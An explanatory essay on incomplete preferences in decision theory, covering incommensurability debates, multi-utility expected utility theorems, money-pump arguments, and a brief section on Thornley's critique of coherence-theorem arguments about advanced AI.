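Some people refuse to compare two options because they think it would be wrong to do so. Raz imagines someone who is indignant at being offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. He explains the indignation by saying that being someone's companion partly consists in refusing to treat companionship and money as exchangeable, so a person who would name a price has chosen a different kind of life. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because it would mean that people who gave up companionship for money were acting against reason, and he thinks they need not be.

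Elizabeth Anderson holds that something is good if it is rational to value it, that is, to take a favourable attitude towards it that stands up to reflection. People value goods in different ways, and there may be no good reason to compare the goods' overall worth. She gives the example of someone who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. In ordinary moral thinking, Anderson says, this person considers what they owe their mother and their friend, not which of the two has more value. Where a comparison would serve no practical purpose, she thinks "this one is better" is neither true nor false.

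Anderson's view therefore poses a problem for any question that asks for a price. In a matching task, a respondent who values a friendship properly would have no figure to give. The refusal would look like Frank's refusal to risk death for a cure, but this respondent would be rejecting the question, whereas Frank had a complete ranking with survival at the top.

Chang replies that people do sometimes have to compare such goods. For example, Anderson thinks ranking all works of art would be pointless, but a curator who can afford only one of two paintings has a reason to compare them. Chang also denies that two goods must share a valuable property to be compared. These replies limit how often Anderson's argument applies, but they don't show that every good has a price. Nora's problem is different, because there is nothing improper about comparing two careers.

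### A ranking that nobody knows

The simplest way to resist the small-improvement argument is to say that either one career is better or the two are exactly equal, and Nora does not know which. There would then be one exact orchestra salary at which the careers were equally good. The table shows what would follow for four possible values of that salary.

| Salary at which music is exactly as good as law | Premise 1 (neither is better when music pays $60,000) | Premise 3 (music at $60,010 is not better than law) |
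|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | False, music is better | False |
| $60,000 | True, they are equal | False |
| $60,005 | False, law is better | False |
| $80,000 | False, law is better | True |

Every row contains a false premise, but Nora cannot tell where the argument goes wrong because she does not know which row is correct. She was entitled to say that she did not know either career to be better, but she mistook this for knowing that neither was better.

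Critics find it hard to see what Nora could be ignorant of. Andersson and Herlitz point out that studying the options further, or asking friends and experts, does not seem to help. She could know in detail what her life would be like in each career and still be unable to rank them.

Ignorance also explains gaps in preferences poorly. If Nora can give each row a probability, she can work out how good she expects each career to be. A ten-dollar rise makes music slightly better in expectation, so if the careers were equal before, she should now prefer music. Her ignorance explains why she cannot say which career is better, but it explains why she still has no preference after the rise only if she also cannot settle on the probabilities.

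Donald Regan (1997) defended complete comparability, at least for G. E. Moore's sense of "good", by appealing to the requirements of practical reason. One might argue along these lines that if Nora chooses law for a reason, that reason should explain why she chose law rather than music. The merits of law alone cannot explain this, since music has merits too. She needs a comparison, and if there were no truth about how the careers compare, she could not make sense of her own choice.

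Raz would reply that a reason can justify choosing law without showing that law is better than music. Exact ties support him, because a shopper who takes one of two identical tins has no reason to take that one rather than the other, and this isn't puzzling. Regan's side can answer that the shopper knows nothing depends on the choice, whereas a great deal depends on Nora's. But even if this answer succeeds, it shows only that Nora would need a comparison to choose for a reason, not that there is one.

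### A ranking that is vague

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, attributes the problem to the vagueness of the word "better". Some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not, but "bald" is too imprecise to settle some cases in between, even for someone who has counted every hair. Similarly, "better" may be too imprecise to determine how Nora should weigh money against the other attractions of a career. Each row of the table is then one acceptable way of making "better" precise, which Broome calls a sharpening. Under supervaluation, the theory of vagueness he uses, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening.

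If the music career pays $150,000, it is better than law on every sharpening, meaning every admissible way of making "better than" precise, so it is simply better. If it pays $60,000, it is better on some sharpenings and worse on others. Since every sharpening either ranks the two careers or makes them equal, it is true that music is better, worse or equally good, although none of the three is true by itself. Completeness still holds as a principle about value, but it no longer guarantees an answer to which career is better.

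The small-improvement argument then fails because every sharpening makes at least one of premises 1 and 3 false, though neither premise is false on every sharpening. Dorr and colleagues explain that each premise can seem acceptable because people hear "not better" as "not definitely better". They compare this to saying that a man with thinning hair is not bald but not *not* bald either.

Broome also argued that Raz's account could not be right. If it is definitely false over some range of salaries that either career is better, the ends of that range will surely be vague. Near the upper end, perhaps at $110,000, it will be false that law is better, but not quite false that music is. By Broome's "collapsing principle", music is then better, since even the slightest advantage is enough. He illustrates the principle with Canberra, which names its suburbs after great Australians. If it is false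 that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye, the next suburb should plainly be named after Exe. Broome thinks this could be plain only if Exe was the greater. The principle therefore makes the vague ends of Raz's range sharp, which would mean that music stops being better than law at one particular dollar, and that is hard to believe.

The collapsing principle has exceptions. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Broome accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, whose only preference about holiday destinations is for large countries over countries that are not large. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, and so definitely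 large, but the same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

Broome's chapter also gives another argument, which he also considers inconclusive. As the orchestra's salary rises from $50,000 to $100,000, music seems to come gradually closer to being better than law. Vagueness explains this, because music is better on more sharpenings as the salary rises. If "music is better than law" were definitely false at every salary in this range, it would be unclear what was increasing.

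In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends the vagueness account without relying on the collapsing principle, arguing that vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about these cases. Everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, so if vagueness is enough, we don't need incomparability or a fourth relation to explain the cases, though either might still exist. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) shows that vagueness and incommensurability are compatible by adding vagueness to a formal model that allows for incommensurability.

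Chang objects that hard choices do not feel like borderline cases. If it is vague whether a man is bald, people can call him bald or not without making a mistake either way. But if Nora decided to call law the better career, she would still wonder whether it was. Dorr and his co-authors reply that the same thing happens with the vague word "good". In a series of careers running from terrible to excellent, alternating between law and music, with no career clearly better than the one before, people are reluctant to say of any two neighbours that one is good and the other isn't. Yet the first career is not good and the last one is, so the line must fall somewhere, and drawing it arbitrarily is no more satisfying than ranking Nora's careers arbitrarily. This is a good reply to Chang's description of vagueness, though it relies on readers having the same reaction to both cases.

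### How comparative words work

Besides explaining away the small-improvement argument, Dorr and his co-authors argue that completeness is part of the logic of comparative words such as "better", "healthier" and "funnier". Their principle, Comparability, says that if two things can both be assessed for some quality, then one has at least as much of it as the other. The principle doesn't cover whether a song is hairier than a number, because neither can be assessed for hairiness.

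One of their arguments starts from the observation that anyone would infer from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's is better. If the papers could be incomparable, the first statement could be true even if Kyle's were not better. But the inference seems safe whichever adjective replaces "good", even an invented one whose meaning nobody knows. The word "not" does not produce this effect by itself, since nobody infers from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that the computer is part of the carburettor.

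An opponent could say that people who use "as good as" take it for granted that the two things are comparable. Dorr and his co-authors test this with sentences such as "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A−". When a speaker takes something for granted, a listener who knows it is false can object, as they could to "Even if Sue stops smoking" if Sue has never smoked. But the sentence about the papers sounds perfectly acceptable even if, for all anyone knows, the papers have very different strengths and weaknesses.

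Their other main argument relies on the principle that any good career is better than any that is not good. Suppose music at $45,010 is just good enough to count as a good career, and music at $45,000 is not. If ten dollars makes no difference when Nora compares music with law, there should be some law career that is incomparable with both. But if that law career is good, it is better than music at $45,000, and if it is not, it is worse than music at $45,010, so it is comparable with one of them either way.

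Believers in incomparability could reply that no career is incomparable with careers on both sides of the line between good and not good. But parallel arguments apply to "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", so incomparability would have to stop at each of those lines too, which would confine it to many narrow bands. Nothing in the small-improvement argument suggests such bands, since ten dollars should matter equally little at any salary.

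Defenders of incomparability could instead reject the principle that a good career is always better than one that isn't good. Carlson and Risberg defend the possibility of incomparability against arguments that depend on this principle in *In defense of value incomparability* (2025). A defender could say that the principle seems obvious because people think of clear cases, such as a fulfilling job and a miserable one. It is less obvious for a music career that is barely good and a law career that barely falls short. Dorr and his co-authors would answer that "any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't healthy" sounds true without exceptions. Ordinary speech supports the principle more strongly than it supports the premises of the small-improvement argument, which philosophers often hedge. But in a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl derive further controversial conclusions from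 Comparability, and acknowledge that some readers will take these as evidence against it.

Even if this argument succeeded, it would help less with preference elicitation than it might seem. The principle is supposed to cover "likes at least as much as", so it applies to preferences as well as value. But its defenders explain hard cases by vagueness, so Nora's preferences could be complete in their sense even if there is no definite answer for an interviewer to record.

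### What a forced answer records

Suppose Nora has to choose between "law" and "music" on a questionnaire, and she ticks "law". Whether her answer is a mistake depends on which account of incommensurability is right.

| Account | What happens when Nora ticks "law" |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | She guesses at a fact. The form loses nothing unless the careers are exactly equal. |
| Vagueness | She makes a vague comparison sharp, in one of several acceptable ways. |
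| Incomparability (Raz) | The form records a ranking where there is none. |
| Parity (Chang) | The form reports a fourth relation as "better". |
| Imprecise equality (Parfit) | The form reports a rough tie as an advantage for law. |
| Permissible rankings (Rabinowicz) | If she does prefer law, the form reports this correctly. An analyst would be wrong to infer that law is better. |

Anderson's objection applies to other questions, such as one asking for the price of a friendship, where any answer would misrepresent how the respondent values the friendship.

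Letting people answer "equal" would solve less than it appears to, because they often use the word loosely. Dorr and his co-authors imagine the chair of a hiring committee who says that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be pedantic to ask whether teaching one more course would have put either candidate ahead. Some people who answer "equal" may therefore mean that the options are roughly tied, or that they cannot compare them.

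A majority also means something different under each account. Suppose 1,000 people in Nora's position answer the question and 600 choose law. If there is a hidden ranking and people guess better than chance, the result is evidence that law is better. If the ranking is vague, the result may show only that more people resolved the vagueness in law's favour. On Rabinowicz's account, it could show how many people hold each of two reasonable preferences, and on Raz's, it could show what people pick when their reasons don't decide the matter.

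## One person with several utility functions: expected utility without completeness

A single utility function cannot represent Nora's preferences if she does not rank law and music, even as equals, but a set of utility functions can. She finds one option at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected value. If one function favours law and another favours music, she does not rank them. Economists have used this idea to build an expected utility theory without completeness.

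### Aumann's one-way utility function

Aumann thought that all the axioms of utility theory describe real people inaccurately, but that only completeness was hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. Some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them and may feel she has no honest answer. Others are too complex to settle by intuition. And some people will state only rough preferences. For example, someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the gamble if those chances are reversed, but be unwilling to say what chances would make her indifferent.

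A defender of completeness could reply that an ideal reasoner would have time to think through complex and hypothetical choices. This reply is less convincing for the cocoa drinker, because it isn't obvious that more time would produce a break-even point.

Aumann showed that without completeness, a utility function can still assign the higher number whenever a person prefers one lottery to another. But a higher number need not mean a preference, as with the gardener's two lists of numbers. Fixing the function's zero and unit also no longer makes it unique. Aumann's 1964 correction reports that one theorem in the original paper was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

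A one-way function is a safe guide because it never ranks an option above one that Nora prefers, but it is a poor record of her preferences.

### Two functions for Nora

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* (2004) that a set of utility functions can exactly represent incomplete preferences between lotteries, provided those preferences still satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. This confirms von Neumann and Morgenstern's expectation that utility without completeness would be many-dimensional, because each option has a list of numbers instead of one.

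Suppose two functions, f and g, represent Nora's preferences. Both give 1 to the best career she can imagine and 0 to the worst. The improved law career is the same job with shorter hours.

| Option | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Improved law | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Music | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| A 60% chance of the best career, otherwise the worst | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Law is higher on f and music is higher on g, so Nora has no preference between them. She prefers improved law to law, since it is higher on both. But improved law is still below music on g, so she has no preference between those two either. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and it shows that she was not indifferent between law and music. She would prefer a law career to music only if it were good enough to score at least 0.8 on g.

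A gamble that gives the best career with probability p and the worst otherwise scores p on both functions. If p is 0.8 or more, the gamble scores at least as high as law on both and higher on g, so she prefers the gamble. If p is 0.4 or less, she prefers law. Between 0.4 and 0.8, law scores higher on f and the gamble scores higher on g, so she has no preference. The same range applies to music, with f and g swapped.

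A standard gamble that allowed for ranges would therefore give law and music the same range, 0.4 to 0.8, and improved law a range of 0.45 to 0.85. Yet Nora prefers improved law to law but doesn't prefer it to music, so the ranges alone don't determine how her options compare. Similarly, Martha's 0.70 and 0.95 describe how her back pain compares with gambles, which doesn't settle how it compares with another illness.

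The theorem leaves open why the functions differ. They could be Broome's sharpenings of a vague word or Rabinowicz's permissible preferences. They need not correspond to separate values such as money and fulfilment, because each function assigns a utility to a whole career. The number of functions doesn't measure anything about Nora, since adding the average of f and g to the set would leave all her preferences unchanged. Drago and colleagues, who learn several utilities from people's comparisons, note that finding the smallest number of utilities that fits a given partial order is computationally hard.

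### Why a set of functions is enough

The proof represents preferences geometrically. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) set out the method, which goes back to Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells, in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. A move from one lottery to another can be written as a list of changes in probability, such as ten percentage points more chance of law and ten fewer of music. A move is called acceptable if the new lottery is at least as good as the old one.

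Independence implies that only the direction of a move matters. If moving ten points from music to law is acceptable, so is moving five points, whatever lottery Nora starts from. Transitivity implies that two acceptable moves in a row combine into another acceptable move. The acceptable moves therefore form a cone, a shape that spreads out in straight lines from a single point. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its surface.

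By a standard theorem of geometry, flat cuts through space are enough to carve out any such cone. Each cut corresponds to a utility function and discards the moves that lower its expected value. If Nora's preferences were complete, every move or its reverse would be acceptable, so the cone would fill at least half the space and one cut would be enough. Because her preferences have gaps, some moves are unacceptable in both directions, so the cone is narrower and requires more than one cut.

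Mixture continuity means that a comparison that holds at a series of probabilities also holds at the limit they approach. This condition is enough for the proof when there are finitely many outcomes. To cover infinitely many, Dubra and colleagues used a stronger condition and asked whether they could weaken it. McCarthy and colleagues showed that mixture continuity is not enough in that case.

The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, so Nora's gaps come from what she wants, not what she believes. Without stated probabilities, a person may be unable to say how likely the outcomes are, which can also leave gaps in her preferences.

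### What a single weighted scale adds

An analyst who needs one number per option can take a weighted average of f and g. The table shows four possible weights on f, with the rest on g.

| Weight on f | Law | Improved law | Music | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | Music, improved law, law |
| 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | Improved law, music, law |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Improved law, then law and music equal |
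| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Improved law, law, music |

Every row ranks improved law above law, which is the only preference Nora has among the three careers. The weight determines the rest of each ranking. Even equal weights add two views that Nora doesn't hold, that law and music are exactly equal and that improved law, with its shorter hours, is therefore better than music.

A weighted average of the two functions never contradicts a preference Nora has, provided both weights are above zero. If she prefers one option to another, it scores at least as high on both functions and higher on one, so its average is higher too. Using f alone would be slightly worse, because f gives 0.8 both to law and to an 80% chance of the best career, and Nora prefers the gamble. *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (Gorno, 2017) shows that, under the theorem's conditions, the set can always be chosen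 so that every function in it gives a higher value to the preferred option.

Conversely, every expected utility function that respects Nora's preferences, and gives 1 to the best career and 0 to the worst, is a weighted average of f and g. This follows from a uniqueness result that McCarthy and colleagues prove in a general form. An analyst who wants a single scale for her therefore only has to choose the weight.

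Nora can choose as if she had complete preferences by picking a weight and sticking to it, and she will never take an option when she prefers another available one. Defenders of a single scale are therefore right that it does no harm to someone who only needs an acceptable decision. But her preferences don't determine the weight. An adviser who uses 0.25 will recommend music over law, one who uses 0.75 will recommend law over music, and neither can justify the choice of weight by anything Nora has told them. If an adviser then reports that her utility for law is 0.7, the number may be a harmless guide to choice, but it falsely describes what she would accept.

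### Choosing when no option is best

Expected utility theory usually tells people to choose the best option, but Nora may not have one. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal option, which has no better alternative. He illustrates the difference with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks. If the donkey cannot rank the haystacks, neither is optimal. But both are maximal, and starving is not, since the donkey prefers either haystack to it. A donkey willing to choose a maximal option will therefore eat instead of starving for lack of an optimal one.

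When preferences are complete, every maximal option is also optimal, because an option that nothing beats must be at least as good as everything else. For Nora, an option can be maximal without being optimal. If she can choose between law, improved law and music, she should not take law, because she prefers improved law. Improved law and music are both maximal, but neither is optimal. As long as her preferences are transitive and the list of options is finite, at least one option is maximal, so she always has a permissible choice despite the gaps in her preferences.

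Choosing a maximal option permits more choices than using a weighted scale. Suppose Nora could become a music teacher, which scores 0.55 on both functions. She prefers neither law nor music to teaching, so teaching is maximal. But whatever the weight, either law or music averages at least 0.6, so teaching never ranks highest on a single scale that respects her preferences. Many people in her position might still like a career that offered something of both.

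A defender of the single scale could reply that Nora can toss a coin between law and music. The toss scores 0.6 on both functions, so she prefers it to teaching. If coin tosses count as options, teaching is no longer maximal. More generally, when every gamble between the available options is also available, each maximal option has the highest score on some weighted average of the functions, although the weight on one function may have to be zero.

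However, the reply has the odd consequence that Nora prefers the toss to teaching, even though the toss will leave her with either law or music and she prefers neither to teaching. Someone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to doubt the independence axiom for people with incomplete preferences, since the toss's value of 0.6 depends on that axiom.

### Continuity conditions that bring completeness back

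Giving up completeness turns out to require giving up something else. Dubra (2011), in *Continuity and completeness under risk*, considers two conditions that both go by the name of continuity. Applied to law and a gamble on the best career, they are:

- The Archimedean condition: if Nora prefers the gamble at some chance of success, she also prefers it at some slightly lower chance.
- Mixture continuity: if she finds the gamble at least as good as law at every chance above some level, she also finds it at least as good at that level.

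Each condition seems harmless alone, but together they rule out gaps in preference. Suppose Nora prefers the gamble at every chance above 80% and has no preference just below 80%. By mixture continuity, she finds the gamble at least as good as law at exactly 80%. If she were indifferent there, she would prefer law at 79%, where she is supposed to have no preference. So she prefers the gamble at 80%, and by the Archimedean condition she must still prefer it slightly below 80%, which contradicts the assumption that she has no preference there.

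If both conditions hold, every career between the best and the worst has an exact indifference point, and those points put all the careers in a single ranking. Dubra proves the general result for lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. If preferences satisfy transitivity and independence and include at least one strict preference, any two of mixture continuity, the Archimedean condition and completeness imply the third.

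The idea is older and does not depend on lotteries. Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved that similar conditions imply completeness if the options form an unbroken range, as salaries do, and the person prefers at least one option to another. Giarlotta and Watson (2020) point out that the requirement of an unbroken range depends on the preferences, although the original statement suggests it is independent of them. The requirement is therefore partly an assumption about the person as well as the options.

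Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, go further by dropping independence. They assume only a weak form of transitivity and show that the two continuity conditions then imply full transitivity and completeness.

Anyone with incomplete preferences must therefore break one of the conditions, and Nora and Martha break different ones. Nora prefers the gamble at exactly 80% but not at any lower chance, so she violates the Archimedean condition. Martha accepts her treatment at every chance above 95% but has no preference at exactly 95%, so she violates mixture continuity. Galaabaatar and colleagues call preferences like Nora's "fragile" and those like Martha's "flimsy".

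The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, as stated earlier, uses the Archimedean version of continuity. The two-function representation drops completeness and also replaces that version of continuity with another.

Both conditions look plausible and together they imply completeness, so one could treat these results as an argument for completeness. One could also treat evidence of incompleteness as an argument against accepting both conditions. Galaabaatar and colleagues describe each condition as impossible to refute by observation. No interviewer could tell, for example, whether Nora's preference stops at exactly 80% or just above it. A gap of forty percentage points is much easier to notice, and if careful questioning finds one, the natural conclusion is that the two conditions don't both hold for her.

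Preferences can be seriously fragile without independence. Galaabaatar and colleagues give an example of someone who prefers one prize to another but cannot compare the better prize with any gamble between the two, however small the chance of the worse one. Independence rules this out, because someone who prefers law to unemployment must also prefer law to any gamble between them. Nora's preferences between law and the gamble are fragile only at exactly 40% and 80%.

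Aumann found the two conditions equally plausible, so he assumed something weaker than either. If a person prefers a gamble between L and M to N, however small the chance of L, she must not prefer N to M. Nora and Martha can both meet this condition, but Frank cannot, because he gives survival absolute priority. He prefers full health with a 90% chance of survival to back pain with the same chance, but he would prefer the back pain if it came with any higher chance of survival, however slight.

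## Whether incomplete preferences are irrational: the money pump and the two opaque boxes

Nora's two utility functions show that a consistent theory can describe her preferences, but not that she is rational to have them. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) lists incommensurable goods among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory describes all rational preferences. Defenders of the theory reply that gaps in preferences like Nora's would let someone lead her into a pointless loss through a series of trades, each of which she finds acceptable.

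### Trading down in two steps

Suppose Nora has an offer of improved law, the law career with shorter hours. A broker lets her swap it for music. She has no preference between them, so she may as well accept. The broker then lets her swap music for ordinary law, and she may accept again for the same reason. She now has ordinary law, although she prefers improved law and could have kept it by refusing to swap. Philosophers call a scheme like this a money pump, because a trader who charged for the swaps could drain a person's savings.

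Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, credits this version to Chang's 1997 essay. Most money pumps target people with cyclic preferences, such as someone who prefers law to music, music to teaching and teaching to law. Such a person prefers making each swap to refusing it, but Nora could refuse either swap without acting against any preference. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that the scheme is therefore a poor way to make money. If Nora takes music and stops, the broker has only exchanged one career for another.

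Gustafsson still thinks that the scheme reveals a mistake, assuming that Nora knows about both offers in advance. The argument has four premises:

1. Making both swaps is irrational, because Nora knowingly ends up with something worse than she could have kept.
2. If a series of choices is irrational and the preferences behind it are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open. When Nora chooses between music and ordinary law, improved law has gone, so neither choice is irrational.
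4. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person actually does later.

The first three premises imply that if Nora makes both swaps, her mistake is giving up improved law for music. This fits what she would regret afterwards, since in that swap she gave up something better than the ordinary law she ends up with. By the fourth premise, that swap is a mistake even if she would then have kept music. So she should refuse music whenever ordinary law might come next.

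### A pump that exploits caution

This caution protects Nora from the two-step scheme, but Gustafsson describes a longer one in which it costs her money. The fees in this version are invented. Nora has the offer of ordinary law, and the broker makes up to four proposals, leaving as soon as she accepts one.

| Proposal | If Nora accepts | If Nora refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps law and pays $10 | She hears proposal 2 |
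| 2 | She keeps law and pays $20 | She hears proposal 3 |
| 3 | She gets music for free | She hears proposal 4 |
| 4 | She gets music and pays $10 | She keeps law for free |

Gustafsson works backwards from proposal 4. Nora has no preference between free law and music for $10, so she might choose either. If she refuses free music at proposal 3, she might therefore pay $10 for it at proposal 4, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to free music. If she is cautious, she accepts it. Proposal 2 is then a choice between law for $20 and free music, and again she might choose either. If she refuses proposal 1, she might therefore pay $20 to keep law, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to keeping it for $10. So if she is cautious, she pays the $10, even though she could have kept law for nothing by refusing all four proposals.

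This scheme forces a loss on Nora if she has to be cautious in Gustafsson's sense. But it seems strange for her to accept a loss to protect herself against a choice that is entirely up to her. She could decide now to refuse everything, and no step of that plan would go against her preferences.

### Refusing anything worse than what she gave up

Thornley proposes a rule that people in Nora's position should never choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. In the two-step scheme, she may swap improved law for music but must then refuse ordinary law. In the longer scheme, having refused free music, she may not pay $10 for it, and having refused to pay $10 for law, she may not pay $20. If she follows the rule, refusing proposal 1 can only lead to free law or free music. She prefers free law to law for $10, and free music is no worse than law for $10, so even Gustafsson's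 kind of caution now favours refusing.

Thornley proves that the rule never makes a person act against her preferences if her preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose Nora has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the rule excludes Y because she prefers X to Y. This goes against her preferences only if she prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, she also prefers X to Z. Both options are therefore worse than X, so with foresight she would not have turned X down. If she did not know what offers were coming, she might still suffer a loss, but we could blame her ignorance rather than her preferences.

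### Whether the rule honours a sunk cost

Under Thornley's rule, what Nora should do now depends on what she could have had earlier. Gustafsson thinks this is a mistake because the loss of improved law is a sunk cost, and only the options still open should guide her.

People usually go wrong about sunk costs by doing something they like less, such as sitting through a dull play because the ticket was expensive. Nora's rule never leads her to do this, because she uses it only to choose between options she doesn't rank. Her preferences don't settle the choice between music and law, so she needs another way to choose. Remembering what she gave up works at least as well as tossing a coin and, unlike the coin, protects her from a loss.

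Gustafsson discusses a similar rule, under which a person sticks to a plan unless she prefers to abandon it. He concedes that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required following this rule, but he doubts that it does. Nora's only reason for not planning to pay $10 for music was that she could have it for free. At proposal 4 she no longer can, so he finds it hard to see why paying would be irrational.

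Thornley does not need to show that it would be. The rule protects Nora as long as she is allowed to follow it and has a good reason to, such as avoiding a loss. Gustafsson needs the stronger claim that Nora must guard against breaking the rule even when she is certain that she will keep it. He replies that his argument for caution does not depend on how sure she is, so its premises should be just as plausible when she is certain. But one could equally reject the premises on the grounds that a person who is certain she will refuse to pay has nothing to be cautious about.

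### What a successful pump would prove

Even if the pump worked, it would directly show only that someone with Nora's preferences could not avoid acting irrationally in one peculiar situation. To conclude that the preferences themselves are irrational, Gustafsson adds the principle that if a combination of preferences would force a person to act irrationally in even one possible situation, it is irrational to have those preferences in every situation. Someone who will never meet such a broker might well question this principle.

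The case for completeness also depends on what a preference is. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, refers to work by the economist Michael Mandler, including a 2005 paper, that contrasts psychological and revealed preference. A psychological preference is a person's own ranking of two options, which she may easily lack. A revealed preference is whatever her choices show, and since Nora always ends up choosing something, her revealed preferences have no gaps. If completeness is about revealed preference, it needs no money pump to support it, but we also can't infer from it whether Nora has a ranking.

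A critic could say that Thornley's rule in effect completes Nora's preferences, because after giving up improved law for music, she always refuses law, as if she preferred music. The critic is right within a single series of trades, since an observer could put whatever she ends up with at the top of some complete ranking.

Across separate decisions, Nora may not behave as if her preferences were complete. She might take music when the only alternative is improved law, but take law when the only alternative is music. No complete ranking that puts improved law above law fits both choices, even if it allows ties. Yet she loses nothing by either choice, and if the two came one after the other, the rule would stop her from giving up improved law and ending up with law. So a person can avoid these losses without having complete preferences or always behaving as if she did.

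Nora could also escape the pump by coming to prefer music to law once she has music. Gustafsson answers that if she has to change her preferences to avoid a loss, something was wrong with them to begin with. This is a reasonable answer to someone who recommends changing preferences, but Nora can follow Thornley's rule and still have no preference between music and law.

Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options when comparing them. On this view, completeness doesn't require people to have a stored opinion about every pair, just as a calculator doesn't need a list of every sum. This partly answers Aumann's point that many choices are too hypothetical for anyone to have considered. It doesn't address Nora's case, because she has compared the two careers carefully and still has no ranking.

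### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley wrote about money pumps because of an argument in AI safety. Researchers in that field have often claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, since any other system would be liable to choose a course of action when a better one was available. They cite what they call coherence theorems, which are supposed to prove that only expected utility maximisers are safe from making such choices.

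Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and a later one by Leonard Savage identify the preferences that expected utility can represent, and have nothing to do with avoiding losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be led into bets that guarantee a loss, but they put no conditions on preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it links avoiding losses to maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

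One could try to repair the argument by combining the complete class theorem with a money pump for completeness. Whenever a system had no preference between two options, a trader would offer whichever swap led the system to a loss. This works only if the system accepts every such swap, and a system that followed Thornley's rule would not. The gap also affects the rest of the case for expected utility, since Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

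### A dollar in one of two closed boxes

Even a person who never trades with brokers may have to choose between gambles, where incomplete preferences raise a different problem. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) considers people who, like Nora, have no preference between two options even after either one is slightly improved. Suppose there are two closed boxes, one containing the contract for the law job and the other the contract for the music job. A coin toss decided which contract went into which box, and Nora does not know how it landed. Someone then adds a dollar to the left-hand box.

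The left-hand box offers Nora better prospects. Each box gives her an equal chance of law or music, but the left-hand box also gives her a dollar. She prefers law with a dollar to law alone, and music with a dollar to music alone.

But suppose she compares what the boxes contain for each way the coin could have landed.

| Coin | Left-hand box | Right-hand box | Nora's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
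| Heads | Law and $1 | Music | None |
| Tails | Music and $1 | Law | None |

In either case, she would have no preference between the boxes if she opened both, and she knows this in advance. So it can seem odd for her to prefer the left-hand box now.

This conflict can't arise with complete preferences. If Nora could rank every pair and did not prefer the left-hand box in either case, she would find music at least as good as law plus a dollar, and so better than law. She would also find law at least as good as music plus a dollar, and so better than music. She would then find each career better than the other, which is impossible.

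Under the rule that every utility function must agree, the box with the dollar is the better choice. For simplicity, suppose a dollar adds 0.01 to the utility of either career on both of Nora's functions.

| Option | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Law and $1 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Music and $1 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Left-hand box (equal chance of either of the above) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Law | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.40 | 0.80 |
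| Right-hand box (equal chance of law or music) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The left-hand box scores higher on both functions, so she prefers it. Whatever the figures, every function favours that box as long as the dollar adds something, however little, to each career on each function.

### Whether she has to take the dollar

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, considers this a reason to reject the rule. In Schoenfield's example, a donor can fund either free meals for homeless people or an arts programme in a low-income school, and the results would be on a par. One charity's office is to the east and the other is to the west, but the donor can't remember which is which. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east and would be glad of a lift. Every function gives going east a higher expected value, because the lift does some good whichever charity is there. The rule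 therefore requires the donor to go east, but Schoenfield thinks going west is also permissible.

Schoenfield's reason is that expected value matters only as a guide to actual value. The donor is certain that going east will not turn out better than going west. Requiring the donor to go east anyway is like a doctor recommending spinach over kale when everyone knows neither is healthier. Schoenfield assumes that parity exists and writes about value, although she suspects that many of her arguments would still apply without objective facts about value. She does not propose a replacement for the rule. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014) also defended a principle that would let Nora take either box.

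A defender of the rule can point out that Nora will get only one of the boxes. Suppose the coin had instead put a law contract in both boxes or a music contract in both. The left-hand box would then be better however the coin landed, and Schoenfield would agree that Nora must take it. Yet each box would give her the same chances as before. The only difference is in the contents of the box she leaves behind, and it is not obvious why that should matter to her.

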